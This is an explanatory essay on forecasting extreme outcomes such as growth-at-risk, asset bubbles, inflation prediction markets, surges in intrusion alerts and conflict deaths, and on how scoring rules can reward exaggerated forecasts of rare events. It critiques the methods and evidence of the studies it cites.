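Economists disagree about whether the same is true of economic growth. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) used quantile regression to forecast US growth over the next quarter and the next year. Its predictors were current growth and the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compiles from 105 measures of financial activity. When financial conditions tightened, the low quantiles of future growth fell sharply and the high quantiles hardly moved.

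Growth-at-risk usually means the 5% quantile of this distribution, and central banks have adopted the idea. According to the review *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), economists at the New York Fed built the framework to update the forecast distribution every six or seven weeks, matching the schedule of the Fed's policy meetings. Others at the Fed have since applied related methods to unemployment and inflation.

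In a quantile regression, the fixed-spread condition means that a predictor has the same coefficient at every quantile, so it shifts the whole distribution without stretching it. *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions* (Lin and Song, 2026) develops a test that can check this condition for the NFCI. The centre of the growth distribution also moves with the NFCI. In the paper's data, with current growth held fixed, a one-unit rise in the NFCI goes with annualized growth that is 1.3 percentage points lower on average in the next quarter and 0.6 points lower over the next four quarters.

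A falling mean and a rising spread are enough to produce the lopsided pattern. Suppose growth has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in calm quarters, and a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points in tight ones. If both distributions are normal, the 95% quantile is 5.5% in calm quarters and 5.4% in tight ones, while the 5% quantile drops from 0.5% to −3.4%. The mean still ranks the two kinds of quarter correctly, but a forecaster who assumed the calm spread in both would put the chance of growth below −2% in a tight quarter at 2%, when it is 13%.

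If the mean and spread always moved together like this, a forecaster could correct the probabilities from the historical record, and the tail model would add nothing to the ranking. Much of the evidence in *Vulnerable Growth* is consistent with that. The paper finds a strong negative correlation between the median and the width of the middle half of the distribution. It also reproduces the lopsided pattern with a simple model that has normal errors and lets only the mean and variance change with conditions. However, it finds that changes in volatility came at least a quarter before changes in the mean. If that lead is reliable, the spread gives a warning that the point forecast lacks.

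To check how well the method would have forecast in practice, they re-estimated it every quarter from 1993 to 2015 using only data for earlier quarters, though the data included later revisions. The quantiles were almost the same as those from the full sample, even during the financial crisis. They measured accuracy by the *predictive score*, the probability density that a forecast placed on the actual outcome. The distributions that used financial conditions often scored higher than those based on current growth alone and rarely scored lower.

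Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) were much more pessimistic in *When Is Growth at Risk?* They summarized many US economic and financial series in a "global factor" common to all of them and a "financial factor" that captures what the financial series share beyond it. They then forecast each quarter from 1984 to 2019 with the same quantile method. Adding the financial factor barely changed the predictive score one quarter ahead and improved it very slightly and unevenly four quarters ahead. All the models gave a low probability to the downturn that began in early 2008. The predicted variance rose only a few quarters into the recession, after credit spreads had jumped, and even then it was unremarkable by 1990s standards. Changes in skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, had no clear relation to recessions. They also estimated the model on 13 advanced economies, and concluded that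 nothing beyond the mean can be estimated well and that financial markets price the risk of a recession only once it is visible.

The studies disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Adrian and colleagues measured what financial conditions add to current GDP growth, while Plagborg-Møller and colleagues measured what a financial factor adds to a factor that already includes financial data. A forecaster who has only GDP figures can learn a lot from financial conditions even if one with a full set of monthly indicators learns little.

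A newer test suggests that the way of scoring matters as well. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, started from a quantile model with 123 economic and financial series and forecast average growth over four quarters, for 70 periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. Adding the NFCI had very different effects in different parts of the distribution:

| Quantiles | Change in pinball loss from adding the NFCI |
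|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 16% lower |
| 30% to 70% | 3.9% higher |
| 75% to 95% | 2.7% higher |
| All 19 quantiles | 0.7% lower |

A forecaster who judged the index by its effect on the median would have dropped it, and one who scored the whole distribution would have seen almost no effect, much as Plagborg-Møller and colleagues did. Ortiz and Rodrigo also tested an index of disagreement within the Fed's policy committee, which a language model trained on formal dissents extracts from the minutes. It showed the opposite pattern, cutting the loss by 5.6% in the centre and leaving the low quantiles unchanged. Different predictors may thus improve point forecasts and tail forecasts, so selecting predictors by squared error can discard those that would improve a tail forecast.

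The 16% gain warrants some caution because the sample opens in the middle of the financial crisis and the four-quarter periods overlap, so Ortiz and Rodrigo treat the 70 outcomes as worth about 20 independent ones. The average also combines forecasts made before a downturn with those made after markets had seized up. If Plagborg-Møller and colleagues are right about 2008, much of the gain probably came from forecasts made after markets seized up.

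Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, examined the average outcome in the lower tail of growth in the G7 countries, with 64 candidate predictors. Their test rejected a US model based only on past growth, because some financial variables were related to its errors. But a procedure that keeps a predictor only if it helps the forecast added none for the US. A relationship can be strong enough to detect in past data but too weak, or too imprecisely estimated, to improve the next forecast.

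*Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Sasaki and Wang, 2025) points out that the usual methods assume a constant tail exponent, and proposes estimates that don't. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) compares quantile regressions that use the NFCI with a model that summarizes 116 economic variables in common factors. The factor model did about as well overall and better for inflation, while the quantile regressions did better for variables that react immediately to financial stress. A financial index's usefulness for forecasting the tail thus depends on how quickly stress affects the variable being forecast.

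For growth, the evidence supports using financial conditions to widen the range of bad outcomes once stress is visible. It gives much less support for using the tail to predict a recession while the mean forecast still looks healthy.

### Asset bubbles

*Understanding Growth-at-Risk* describes the same growth data as switching between a calm regime of high growth and a volatile regime of low growth. A forecaster who doesn't know which regime comes next has to mix the two distributions, and if they are far enough apart, the mixture has two peaks. Asset bubbles like those Peignon and colleagues simulated are an extreme example, because the mean falls in the gap between further growth and a crash.

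Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, work with a family of models in which this happens. The simplest is

X(today) = 0.9 × X(tomorrow) + shock.

The equation runs backwards in time, and it produces these climbs and crashes. Suppose that X is usually near zero and has reached 100. Either today's shock was enormous, in which case the climb ends today and tomorrow's value is ordinary, or tomorrow's value is itself very large, in which case it must be about 100/0.9 = 111. When the shocks have a tail exponent of α, the second possibility has a probability of 0.9 to the power α. With α = 1, the fattest tail that Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated, there is a 90% chance of 111 and a 10% chance of a crash.

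The mean for tomorrow is 0.9 × 111 = 100, the same as today's value. This holds at every horizon, because the value grows by the same factor as the chance of survival shrinks. A forecast of the mean is therefore "no change" throughout the bubble, although the value will either climb or crash. The median is no better, because it follows the climb for as long as the chance of survival is above 50%. It is 188 for six periods ahead and close to zero for seven.

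Suppose another asset is normally worth 100 and rarely moves far from that price. Both assets have a mean of 100 tomorrow, but the first has a 10% chance of losing nearly everything. A forecaster can tell them apart by comparing each price with its usual level, so both parts of the condition are met. Dumitrescu and colleagues argue that point forecasts "become meaningless" in such cases. This is true for an investor who holds a single bubble, but one with small stakes in many unrelated bubbles would still want to know the mean.

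In this model the chance of a crash is 10% in every period of the climb, so the tail forecast describes how bad the crash will be but not when it will come. In theory, with a version that has two future terms, a forecaster can work out the height of the peak and the date of the crash from the shape of the climb. But this depends on the price following the model, and actual market prices may not. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that their neural network forecast the whole distribution better than existing methods, both in simulations and for natural gas prices.

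### Inflation releases

Prediction markets let us compare a mean and a tail probability from the same source. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if, say, monthly inflation is above 0.3%. If that contract costs 60 cents and the contract for inflation above 0.4% costs 25 cents, the implied chance of a figure between the two is about 35%. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, assembled such distributions for the monthly US consumer price index and computed a mean from each by placing the probability of each range at its midpoint.

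In one exercise, Angelini tested warning rules on 40 releases of headline inflation, using prices from one hour before publication. A reading above 0.4% counted as high, and there were 13 of these. The last row of this table is a further rule whose results follow from Angelini's figures for each third of the releases:

| Warn when | Warnings | High readings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
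| Median of the Reuters poll of economists is above 0.4% | 8 | 8 of 13 | 0 |
| Kalshi mean is above 0.4% | 8 | 8 of 13 | 0 |
| Kalshi probability of more than 0.4% is at least 50% | 11 | 10 of 13 | 1 |
| Kalshi probability is in the top two thirds | 26 | 12 of 13 | 14 |

Angelini concludes that the upper tail catches high readings that point forecasts miss. However, the tail rule was right on 36 releases, only one more than each point rule. If the tail rule caught the same eight high readings as a point rule, the two disagreed on only three releases, and the tail rule was right on two of them. Coin tosses would get at least two of the three right half the time.

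The test also doesn't really involve the tail, because a 50% cut-off on an exceedance probability is a rule about the median. The exercise therefore compares two point forecasts from one distribution. Even the gap between them may partly come from how Angelini calculates the mean. The top range has no upper end, so Angelini has to choose a value for it, and chooses a cautious one. Suppose the market gives 55% to inflation above 0.4%, 30% to the range from 0.3% to 0.4%, and 15% to the range from 0.2% to 0.3%. If the top range counts as 0.45%, the mean is 0.39%, which is below the 0.4% threshold, and the mean rule gives no warning. If it counts as 0.50%, the mean is 0.42% and the rule gives a warning. The median is above 0.4% in both cases.

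A genuine tail rule would warn at a much lower probability. The last row of the table approximates this by extending the warnings to the middle third of releases, where the average probability was 9%. This catches two more high readings but adds at least 11 false alarms. An hour before publication, traders have mostly settled on an outcome, so a low cut-off catches few additional high readings.

Angelini's other result comes closer to the question. When headline inflation and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) are pooled, there were 30 cases in which the Kalshi mean was within 0.05 points of the economists' median but the probability of exceeding 0.4% was in the top third. Half of them ended above 0.4%, compared with 26% of all 77 releases. (The top third of 77 releases contains only about 26, so this count must use a different dividing line.)

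The mean in these cases was ordinary only in the sense that it agreed with the economists' forecast. If they expected 0.5% and the Kalshi mean was 0.5%, the case counts, although both point forecasts already indicated high inflation. A fair test would compare releases with the same mean and different tail probabilities, but the 30 cases have no such comparison group. In a regression in the same paper that holds the economists' median and the range of their forecasts fixed, a tail probability 10 points higher went with a frequency of high inflation that was 7 points higher at the 0.3% and 0.5% thresholds and 4 points higher at the 0.4% threshold, where the standard error was 2 points. So the tail probability held information that the economists' forecasts lacked. But the regression doesn't hold the Kalshi mean fixed, and that mean may contain the same information.

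The claim that inflation news changes the shape of the distribution without moving its centre has a similar problem. After a reading 0.1 points above the economists' forecast, the market's probability that the next reading would exceed 0.3% was 4.7 points higher, with the new forecast held fixed. If the upper tail had grown around an unchanged centre, the probability of exceeding the new forecast by 0.1 points should also have risen. It rose by only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

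The market's probabilities were least reliable in cases that looked safe, where a tail forecast should be most useful. One week before publication, tail probabilities in the lowest third of cases averaged 0.0%, but inflation exceeded 0.4% in 5 of those 25 cases. In the middle third, where the average was 4.5%, it did so in 1 of 24. Inflation still exceeded 0.4% in 4 of the 25 cases in the lowest third a day ahead, and in 2 of 26 an hour ahead. Trading in these contracts can be thin and the latest price several hours old, and Angelini warns that prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. A price near zero may therefore reflect a lack of interest in the contract as much as confidence that inflation will stay low.

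## Forecasting entry into a high-intensity regime

A warning is most useful before a surge begins. By the second week of an influenza wave, staff can see that the hospital is full, and they needed the forecast before the wave started. Overall scores often hide the difference between predicting that a surge will start and predicting that it will continue. When surges last, most surge periods follow other surge periods, and a forecaster can get those right by assuming that the current surge will continue.

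### What persistence gets right

Suppose a system is either calm or in a surge. At each step, which could be a minute or a month, a calm system has a 0.5% chance of entering a surge, and a system in a surge has a 90.5% chance of staying in it. Over a long record, about as many surges start as end. If s is the share of steps spent in a surge, then

0.005 × (1 − s) = 0.095 × s,

which gives s = 0.05. Surges therefore fill 5% of the record. They last 10.5 steps on average, and the calm spells between them last 200. Over 20,000 steps, the persistence forecast does as follows:

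| | Surge at the next step | Calm at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Surge now, so forecast a surge | 905 | 95 |
| Calm now, so forecast calm | 95 | 18,905 |

The forecast never predicts a surge from a calm state, so it misses all 95 onsets. It is still right 99% of the time, with precision and hit rate both at 90.5% and an AUC of 0.95.

A persistence forecaster could state probabilities of 90.5% during a surge and 0.5% otherwise. That forecast has a Brier skill score of 0.81 against the base rate, and nobody can improve on it, because these are the true probabilities and the onsets are pure chance. In the invented hospital, where surges last a day, a forecaster who could tell the riskier mornings from the quieter ones had a Brier skill score of only 0.032, but only that forecaster gave any warning of new surges.

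### Scoring the onsets

The simplest remedy is to score only the steps that start calm. Of the chain's 19,000 calm steps, 95 lead to a surge, so the base rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose a model warns before half of the onsets and on 1% of the other calm steps. Its precision on calm steps is only 20%, but persistence never warns on those steps.

Scoring all the steps together would rank persistence above the model on accuracy and precision, even though only the model warns of an onset. If the model also forecasts a surge whenever one is under way, its accuracy is 98.3% and its precision 77%, both lower than persistence achieves. Its hit rate is higher, at 95%.

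The table of results should also include the persistence forecast, preferably in its probability version. A skill score against the base rate mostly reflects how long surges last, whereas one against persistence measures what the model adds to knowing the current state.

Many studies label a case positive if a surge occurs at any time within a window, which ignores *lead time*. A warning one minute before a surge counts as much as one 30 minutes before, although only the earlier warning leaves time to call in staff. Scoring each minute separately can also understate a model's performance. A model that starts warning three minutes before every surge is right on only three of the 30 minutes before each one, a hit rate of 10%, even though it never misses a surge. Reporting the share of surges caught at each lead time avoids both problems.

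Finally, forecasters have to decide how long a calm spell must last before the next surge counts as new. A rate that hovers around the threshold can cross it ten times in an hour, and if each crossing counts as an onset, nine of the ten will be easy to predict. Forecasters of rapid intensification in hurricanes and of influenza trends avoid part of this difficulty by predicting the change instead of the level.

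### Intrusion alerts

The study of 251 million intrusion alerts by Gurjar and Camp shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of skill afterwards. They trained a separate model for each severity class that the detection software assigns. Each model consists of gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. It has three inputs:

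- the smoothed alert rate, which is 0.3 times the current minute's count plus 0.7 times the previous smoothed rate;
- momentum, the latest one-minute change in the smoothed rate divided by the rate's standard deviation over five minutes;
- volatility, the standard deviation of momentum over five minutes.

They trained the models on data from 6 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 and tested them on the period from 16 January to 2 February. They deleted the 30 minutes on either side of the boundary, so the training labels didn't depend on the test period. The scores were very high:

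| Severity class | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 99.3% | 0.9987 | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Major | 99.6% | 0.9997 | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Minor | 99.6% | 0.9995 | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Informational | 99.0% | 0.9992 | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Unknown | 95.9% | 0.9968 | 89.5% | 69.3% |

Gurjar and Camp describe the task as forecasting entry into an extreme regime, but their label (a surge at any time in the next 30 minutes) is also positive for nearly every minute inside a surge. The model's inputs include the current rate, which reveals whether a surge is already under way. The paper doesn't compare the model with a persistence forecast, score the calm minutes separately or report lead times.

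It is possible to work out how well persistence would do on this label. An isolated surge of L minutes makes L + 29 minutes positive, namely the 30 minutes before it and all but the last of its own. Forecasting a surge whenever the rate is already above the threshold gets L − 1 of these right, so its hit rate is

(L − 1) / (L + 29).

Persistence has a hit rate of 80% if surges last two hours on average, 92% if they last six hours and 98% if they last a day. It would match the model's hit rate on critical alerts if those surges lasted a little over six hours on average. Gurjar and Camp don't report how long surges lasted, but they show that the alert rate falls at night, so busy daytime hours could easily stay above the threshold for a long time. The model's inputs also reflect only the last few minutes, so an AUC above 0.99 for events up to half an hour away is easier to explain if most of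 those events had already begun.

Gurjar and Camp ran an *ablation*, removing inputs to see how much each contributes, but the text and the table disagree, which leaves it unclear how much of the skill comes from the current rate. According to the text, removing the current rate lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, from 0.934 to 0.024 for minor alerts and from 0.867 to 0.003 for the larger unknown group. The table lists these values (with 0.025 for minor alerts) under models without *momentum* and has no column for models without the current rate. The paper's list of planned experiments doesn't include such a model either. The table's caption attributes performance to changes in the rate and not to its level, while the text calls the rate the dominant input. The text also gives the same score for critical alerts, 0.451, once for a model without volatility and once for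 a model with the rate alone.

The text's account is more believable. A model that still had the current rate could at least copy the persistence forecast, so an F1 score near zero would mean that surges hardly ever lasted more than a minute or two. Five minutes of history would then be unlikely to forecast them almost perfectly. Both results make sense if the models that scored near zero lacked the current rate. In that case, the rate supplied most of the skill, as expected if the models mainly forecast the continuation of surges.

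Forecasting continuation can help a security team decide, during a flood of alerts, whether to keep extra analysts on duty. But the published scores can't show whether the team would have had any warning before the flood began. Gurjar and Camp write that their findings "do not establish a general early-warning system".

### Conflict deaths as a chain of states

A forecaster can instead model the transitions directly. Gurjar and Camp tried a *hidden Markov model*, which infers the states from the data, but it found no stable states in the alerts. Randahl and Vegelius (2024) define the states themselves in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, which forecasts each country's monthly deaths from armed conflicts that involve a government.

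Each country is in one of four states, depending on whether the conflict killed anyone this month and last month:

| State | Deaths last month | Deaths this month | Possible states next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | No | No | Peaceful, escalation |
| Escalation | No | Yes | War, de-escalation |
| War | Yes | Yes | War, de-escalation |
| De-escalation | Yes | No | Peaceful, escalation |

Only two states can follow any given state, so each forecast is a choice between two outcomes. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability of each outcome from a country's current state and 12 inputs. Eleven of the inputs summarize groups of variables on politics, past violence, development, military spending, population, environment and conflict in neighbouring countries. The twelfth is a running total of past deaths in which each death's weight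 halves every 12 months.

A quantile forest then estimates the distribution of deaths for countries in the escalation and war states. The other two states have no deaths by definition, so the forest learns only from months with deaths.

Randahl and Vegelius produce forecasts by simulation. They draw next month's state using the estimated probabilities, draw a number of deaths from the forest's distribution if that state involves deaths, and repeat from the new state. One run might give a peaceful country six quiet months, an escalation with three deaths and then a war with 40 deaths in its first month. Many runs together form the predictive distribution for each month. For a country that has long been at peace, nearly all runs contain no deaths and a few contain a war. According to the model summary in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the model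 runs 15 months past the last data.

This model separates onset from continuation, but the onset it forecasts is not the start of a high-intensity regime. Even one death after a month without any puts a country in the "escalation" state, and another the next month puts it in the "war" state. A country that goes from five deaths a month to 5,000 therefore stays in the war state. Only the quantile forest could warn of that jump, and it can't forecast more deaths than occurred in the worst month of its training data.

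The model learns from all countries together, which matters most for countries that have always been at peace. In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) study forecasts that use only a country's own record, and find that many records contain a single state. If a country has always been at peace, counting past transitions gives a zero probability of leaving peace, so a set of its most probable futures contains only continued peace, however high the confidence level.

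Basarkar and colleagues compare this with *conformal prediction*, which attaches a proposed future to the country's history and cuts the result into blocks that each begin with the same state. Shuffling the blocks leaves the number of transitions unchanged. The proposed future enters the set unless it looks unusual beside the shuffled versions. But if it ends in a state that the country has never been in, there are no earlier blocks to shuffle, and the method compares the future only with itself. It then includes the future in a 90% set at random, nine times out of ten, whether the country has been at peace for five years or fifty. The first method rules out an onset in this case, and neither method estimates how likely one is.

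### The VIEWS challenge

Randahl and Vegelius built their model for a competition run by VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. For each year from 2018 to 2023, the teams forecast every month using data up to the previous October. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before it happened, using data up to April 2024.

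The main score is the CRPS, and a secondary one is a logarithmic score for the probability that the forecast gave to the right range of deaths, such as none, 1–2 or 101–250. Lower is better for both. These are some of the country-level results for 2018–2023:

| Forecast | CRPS | Binned logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which averages what followed similar past sequences | 44.9 | 0.68 |
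| Observed Markov model | 45.9 | 0.58 |
| ConflictForecast, which uses news topics | 47.5 | 0.62 |
| Benchmark: the country's previous 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 |
| Benchmark: always zero deaths | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| Benchmark: the last observed month, repeated | 158.2 | 1.14 |

The observed Markov model's CRPS was 19% lower than that of always forecasting zero and 7% lower than that of the 12-month benchmark, which treats the last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes. It also had the best logarithmic score of any entry. Only this model and ConflictForecast beat all four of VIEWS's country-level benchmarks on all three of the competition's scores.

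Persistence, which repeats the last observed month, did badly here, mostly because of 2023. It beat the zero forecast in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but its CRPS in 2023 was 679 because it carried October 2022's deaths through the whole year. Persistence is hard to beat a month ahead but weak a year ahead, when forecasts based on a country's recent history do better.

The averages also depend on very few cases. Nine of the ten largest CRPS values for the zero forecast came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the 12-month benchmark had a CRPS of 124, slightly worse than the zero forecast's 121.

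The averages are also poor evidence about onsets because knowing the risk of one barely improves the CRPS. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a month with 120 deaths and otherwise has none. Always forecasting zero has an expected CRPS of 1.2, and forecasting the exact probabilities has one of 1.19, which is only 1% better. Restricting the CRPS to high death tolls doesn't change that ratio. The binned logarithmic score improves by about 18%, so it is better for judging warnings to peaceful countries.

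PRIO reported in February 2025 that the simple 12-month benchmark was leading the country-level rankings for forecasts of the true future, closely followed by the observed Markov model and a Bayesian regression model by Patrick Brandt. Brandt's model had a CRPS of 132 for 2018–2023, more than twice that of always forecasting zero, so its performance in those years was a poor guide to its later ranking.

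VIEWS also ran the competition on a grid of cells about 55 km across, covering Africa and the Middle East. The model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) ranked first among the teams' entries for July 2024 to June 2025. The 12-month benchmark had been ahead of it in February, and because the ranking covers only the teams' entries, it doesn't show whether the model overtook the benchmark. Like the Markov model, this model forecasts whether anyone will die and how many in separate steps. If the first step gives a 3% chance of deaths, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 draws come from a distribution fitted to cells with deaths, and the other 970 are zeros.

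Its CRPS was 10–12% better than that of always forecasting zero in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but 1.6% better in 2021 and 0.9% better in 2022, when deaths were far higher. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models predict where people will die better than when, because most data on the causes of conflict hardly change from month to month. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the draws were zeros in a year with substantial deaths.

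### From yes or no to distributions

VIEWS moved away from yes-or-no forecasts because the probability of a conflict doesn't measure how bad it will be. Hegre and colleagues compare a country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths to one with a 60% chance of a single death. If the target is any death, the second country looks 60 times as risky, although the first may be heading for a war. Raising the threshold to 100 deaths would fix this case but leave out smaller conflicts.

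VIEWS's previous competition asked for forecasts of the change in the number of deaths, because counting deaths takes account of a conflict's size. Most entries did worse than a forecast of no change, and even sophisticated models failed to anticipate outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places. Hegre and colleagues argue that point forecasts are least informative before large-scale violence begins. Tension can last for years without turning into war, so the most likely number of deaths in the next month remains zero until the war starts.

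A forecast of the mean would at least rise with the risk, but unlike a predictive distribution, it can't show whether a country faces a small conflict or a small chance of a large one. Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that they say have the same mean, 1.2 deaths. The second country has a 60% chance of one death, though, so its mean is actually 0.6. If it had a 60% chance of two deaths, the means would be equal and the argument would hold.

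The current competition also scores the raw number of deaths instead of its logarithm, which Hegre and colleagues expect to reward models that forecast more than zero. This also makes a few very large wars dominate the average, as the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine did.

### Do surges have precursors?

Onset forecasts can work only if something changes before a surge begins. In the two-state chain nothing changes beforehand, so no model can forecast its onsets better than a constant forecast of 0.5%. Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for a general precursor called *critical slowing down*. A lake or an ice sheet in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. If the forces that pull it back weaken, it recovers more slowly, and eventually a small disturbance can tip it into a different state.

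A forecaster might look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive deviations from the usual level. In a simple model, each deviation is φ times the previous one, plus a random shock with variance 1, where φ is between 0 and 1. The correlation between successive deviations is φ and their variance is 1/(1 − φ²), so both rise as φ approaches 1 and the pull back to normal weakens.

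| φ | Steps for half of a deviation to disappear | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Rising correlation and variance can warn of a transition even while the average stays the same, giving information that a point forecast lacks. But this works only if the surge comes from a gradual loss of stability, not from one large outside shock such as a cyberattack. Variance can also rise because shocks have become larger, even if the system is no closer to tipping, and estimating a trend in the correlation takes many observations.

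Much of the evidence for these signals came from records of systems that had already collapsed. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that choosing records this way can create the signal. They simulated systems whose stability never changed but which occasionally flipped to another state by chance, and kept only the runs that flipped. The usual indicators gave false positives in these runs much more often than they should have. To flip by chance, a system has to wander unusually far from its normal state, and a long excursion in one direction looks like slow recovery and growing variance.

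The general mistake is to confuse how often a signal precedes a surge with how often a surge follows the signal. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of the onsets in the two-state chain and on 10% of the other calm steps. Someone who studied only the surges would think it a good predictor, but an onset would follow only 3.9% of its appearances. Counting the signal in all calm periods, including those that stayed calm, avoids this mistake.

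Gurjar and Camp describe a "buildup" pattern in their alert data, with positive momentum and moderate volatility, that often comes before a surge. They don't report how often the pattern occurs without a surge following. They also say that a region of high momentum and high volatility contains under 2% of the minutes but the vast majority of extreme events. This is hard to reconcile with their scores. For critical alerts, the accuracy, precision and hit rate imply that about 5% of the test minutes were positive, so 2% of the minutes could contain at most two fifths of the positive ones.

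Another test suggests that any build-up is short. They fitted a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each alert temporarily makes further alerts more likely. The effect was much smaller on the full data than on a 1% sample. It was strongest when they counted alerts over one or two minutes and weakened quickly over longer intervals. Because it fades within a few minutes, it can't give a security team half an hour's notice.

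It would help if the largest surges were also the easiest to predict. Whether they are depends on how the shocks are distributed. Suppose a quantity crosses a threshold when its current level plus a random shock is high enough, and compare a system that starts one unit higher than usual with one that starts at its usual level. The head start makes a crossing more likely by the following factors:

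| Distribution of the shocks | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Fat tail, exponent 2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

With normal shocks, the system almost never reaches an extreme value unless its level is already high, so the present level predicts larger events better than smaller ones. With fat-tailed shocks, one huge shock can carry the system over the threshold from any level, so the present level becomes a weaker predictor as events get larger. Hallerberg and Kantz found the same pattern in 2008 for sudden jumps in simulated series.

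The starting level can also make large events look predictable for the wrong reason. A value far above the threshold often follows one that was already above it, so part of the skill on large events again comes from persistence. Baggio and Muzy found that their forecasts improved as events became rarer for extreme wind but not for extreme rain, and they didn't score onsets separately. The distribution of conflict deaths is skewed even on a logarithmic scale. If the largest wars behave like the fat-tailed row of the table, they are no easier to predict than small ones, and quite possibly harder.

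## Scoring forecasts on extreme events without rewarding exaggeration

Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasters only after disasters favours those who always predict one and makes skilled forecasters look bad. They call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Scoring forecasts of wars or floods only on the large ones creates this problem, and people often judge forecasters the same way in public. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became famous for it. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison after a trial over their failure to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later cleared the scientists.

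### A forecaster who always exaggerates

In their simulation, they compared three forecasters over 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run average, 0. The "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5.

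| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist's error is ten times the ideal forecaster's, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist has the lower error. The extremist's forecasts are useless as warnings because about 93% of them fall in the range that only 5% of outcomes reach.

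The extremist scores better because an honest forecast is usually too low on cases selected for being high, as with the forecasts of record heat. The largest 5% of outcomes average 2.06, and the predictable part accounts for only a third of that. In these cases the ideal forecast is therefore too low by 1.37 on average, while the extremist's is too high by 1.13.

Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist scores better on the largest outcomes only when the outcome is hard to predict. When the noise is small, adding 2.5 increases the error even on those outcomes, but a smaller addition still reduces it. With a noise variance of v, the addition that minimizes the error on the largest 5% of outcomes is 2.06 × v, which is above zero unless the forecast is perfect. If noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, a forecaster can still improve this score by adding 0.2 to every forecast.

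### Why a weight on the outcome fails

Scoring only the extreme cases amounts to multiplying each case's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, with a weight of 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. Suppose that S is a proper scoring rule and the outcomes have density g. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) × g(y) × S(F, y) dy.

Dividing w(y) × g(y) by its total gives another density. Apart from a constant factor, the forecaster's expected score is therefore what it would be if the outcomes came from that density instead of from g. Because S is proper, the best forecast is

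f(y) = w(y) × g(y) / ∫ w(z) × g(z) dz,

which differs from the truth unless the weight is constant. The weighted score is improper, and the formula tells a forecaster exactly how to exploit it.

Suppose the invented hospital scores its forecaster only on overflow days, when more than 150 patients arrive. The best forecast every morning is then that overflow is certain and that an average of about 203 patients will arrive, whether the true chance of overflow is 5% or 20%. The forecaster therefore has no reason to distinguish a 5% chance from a 20% chance. Milder weights distort forecasts less, but if overflow days count ten times as much as other days, the best forecast when the true chance of overflow is 19% is 70%. Rebalancing a classifier's training data inflates its probabilities in the same way.

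Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem on real data in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*. They trained a model to correct two-day wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, weighting errors more heavily when the observed wind was strong. For winds above the 90th percentile, its CRPS was 26% better than a conventionally trained model's. But over all days, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it forecast strong winds far too often.

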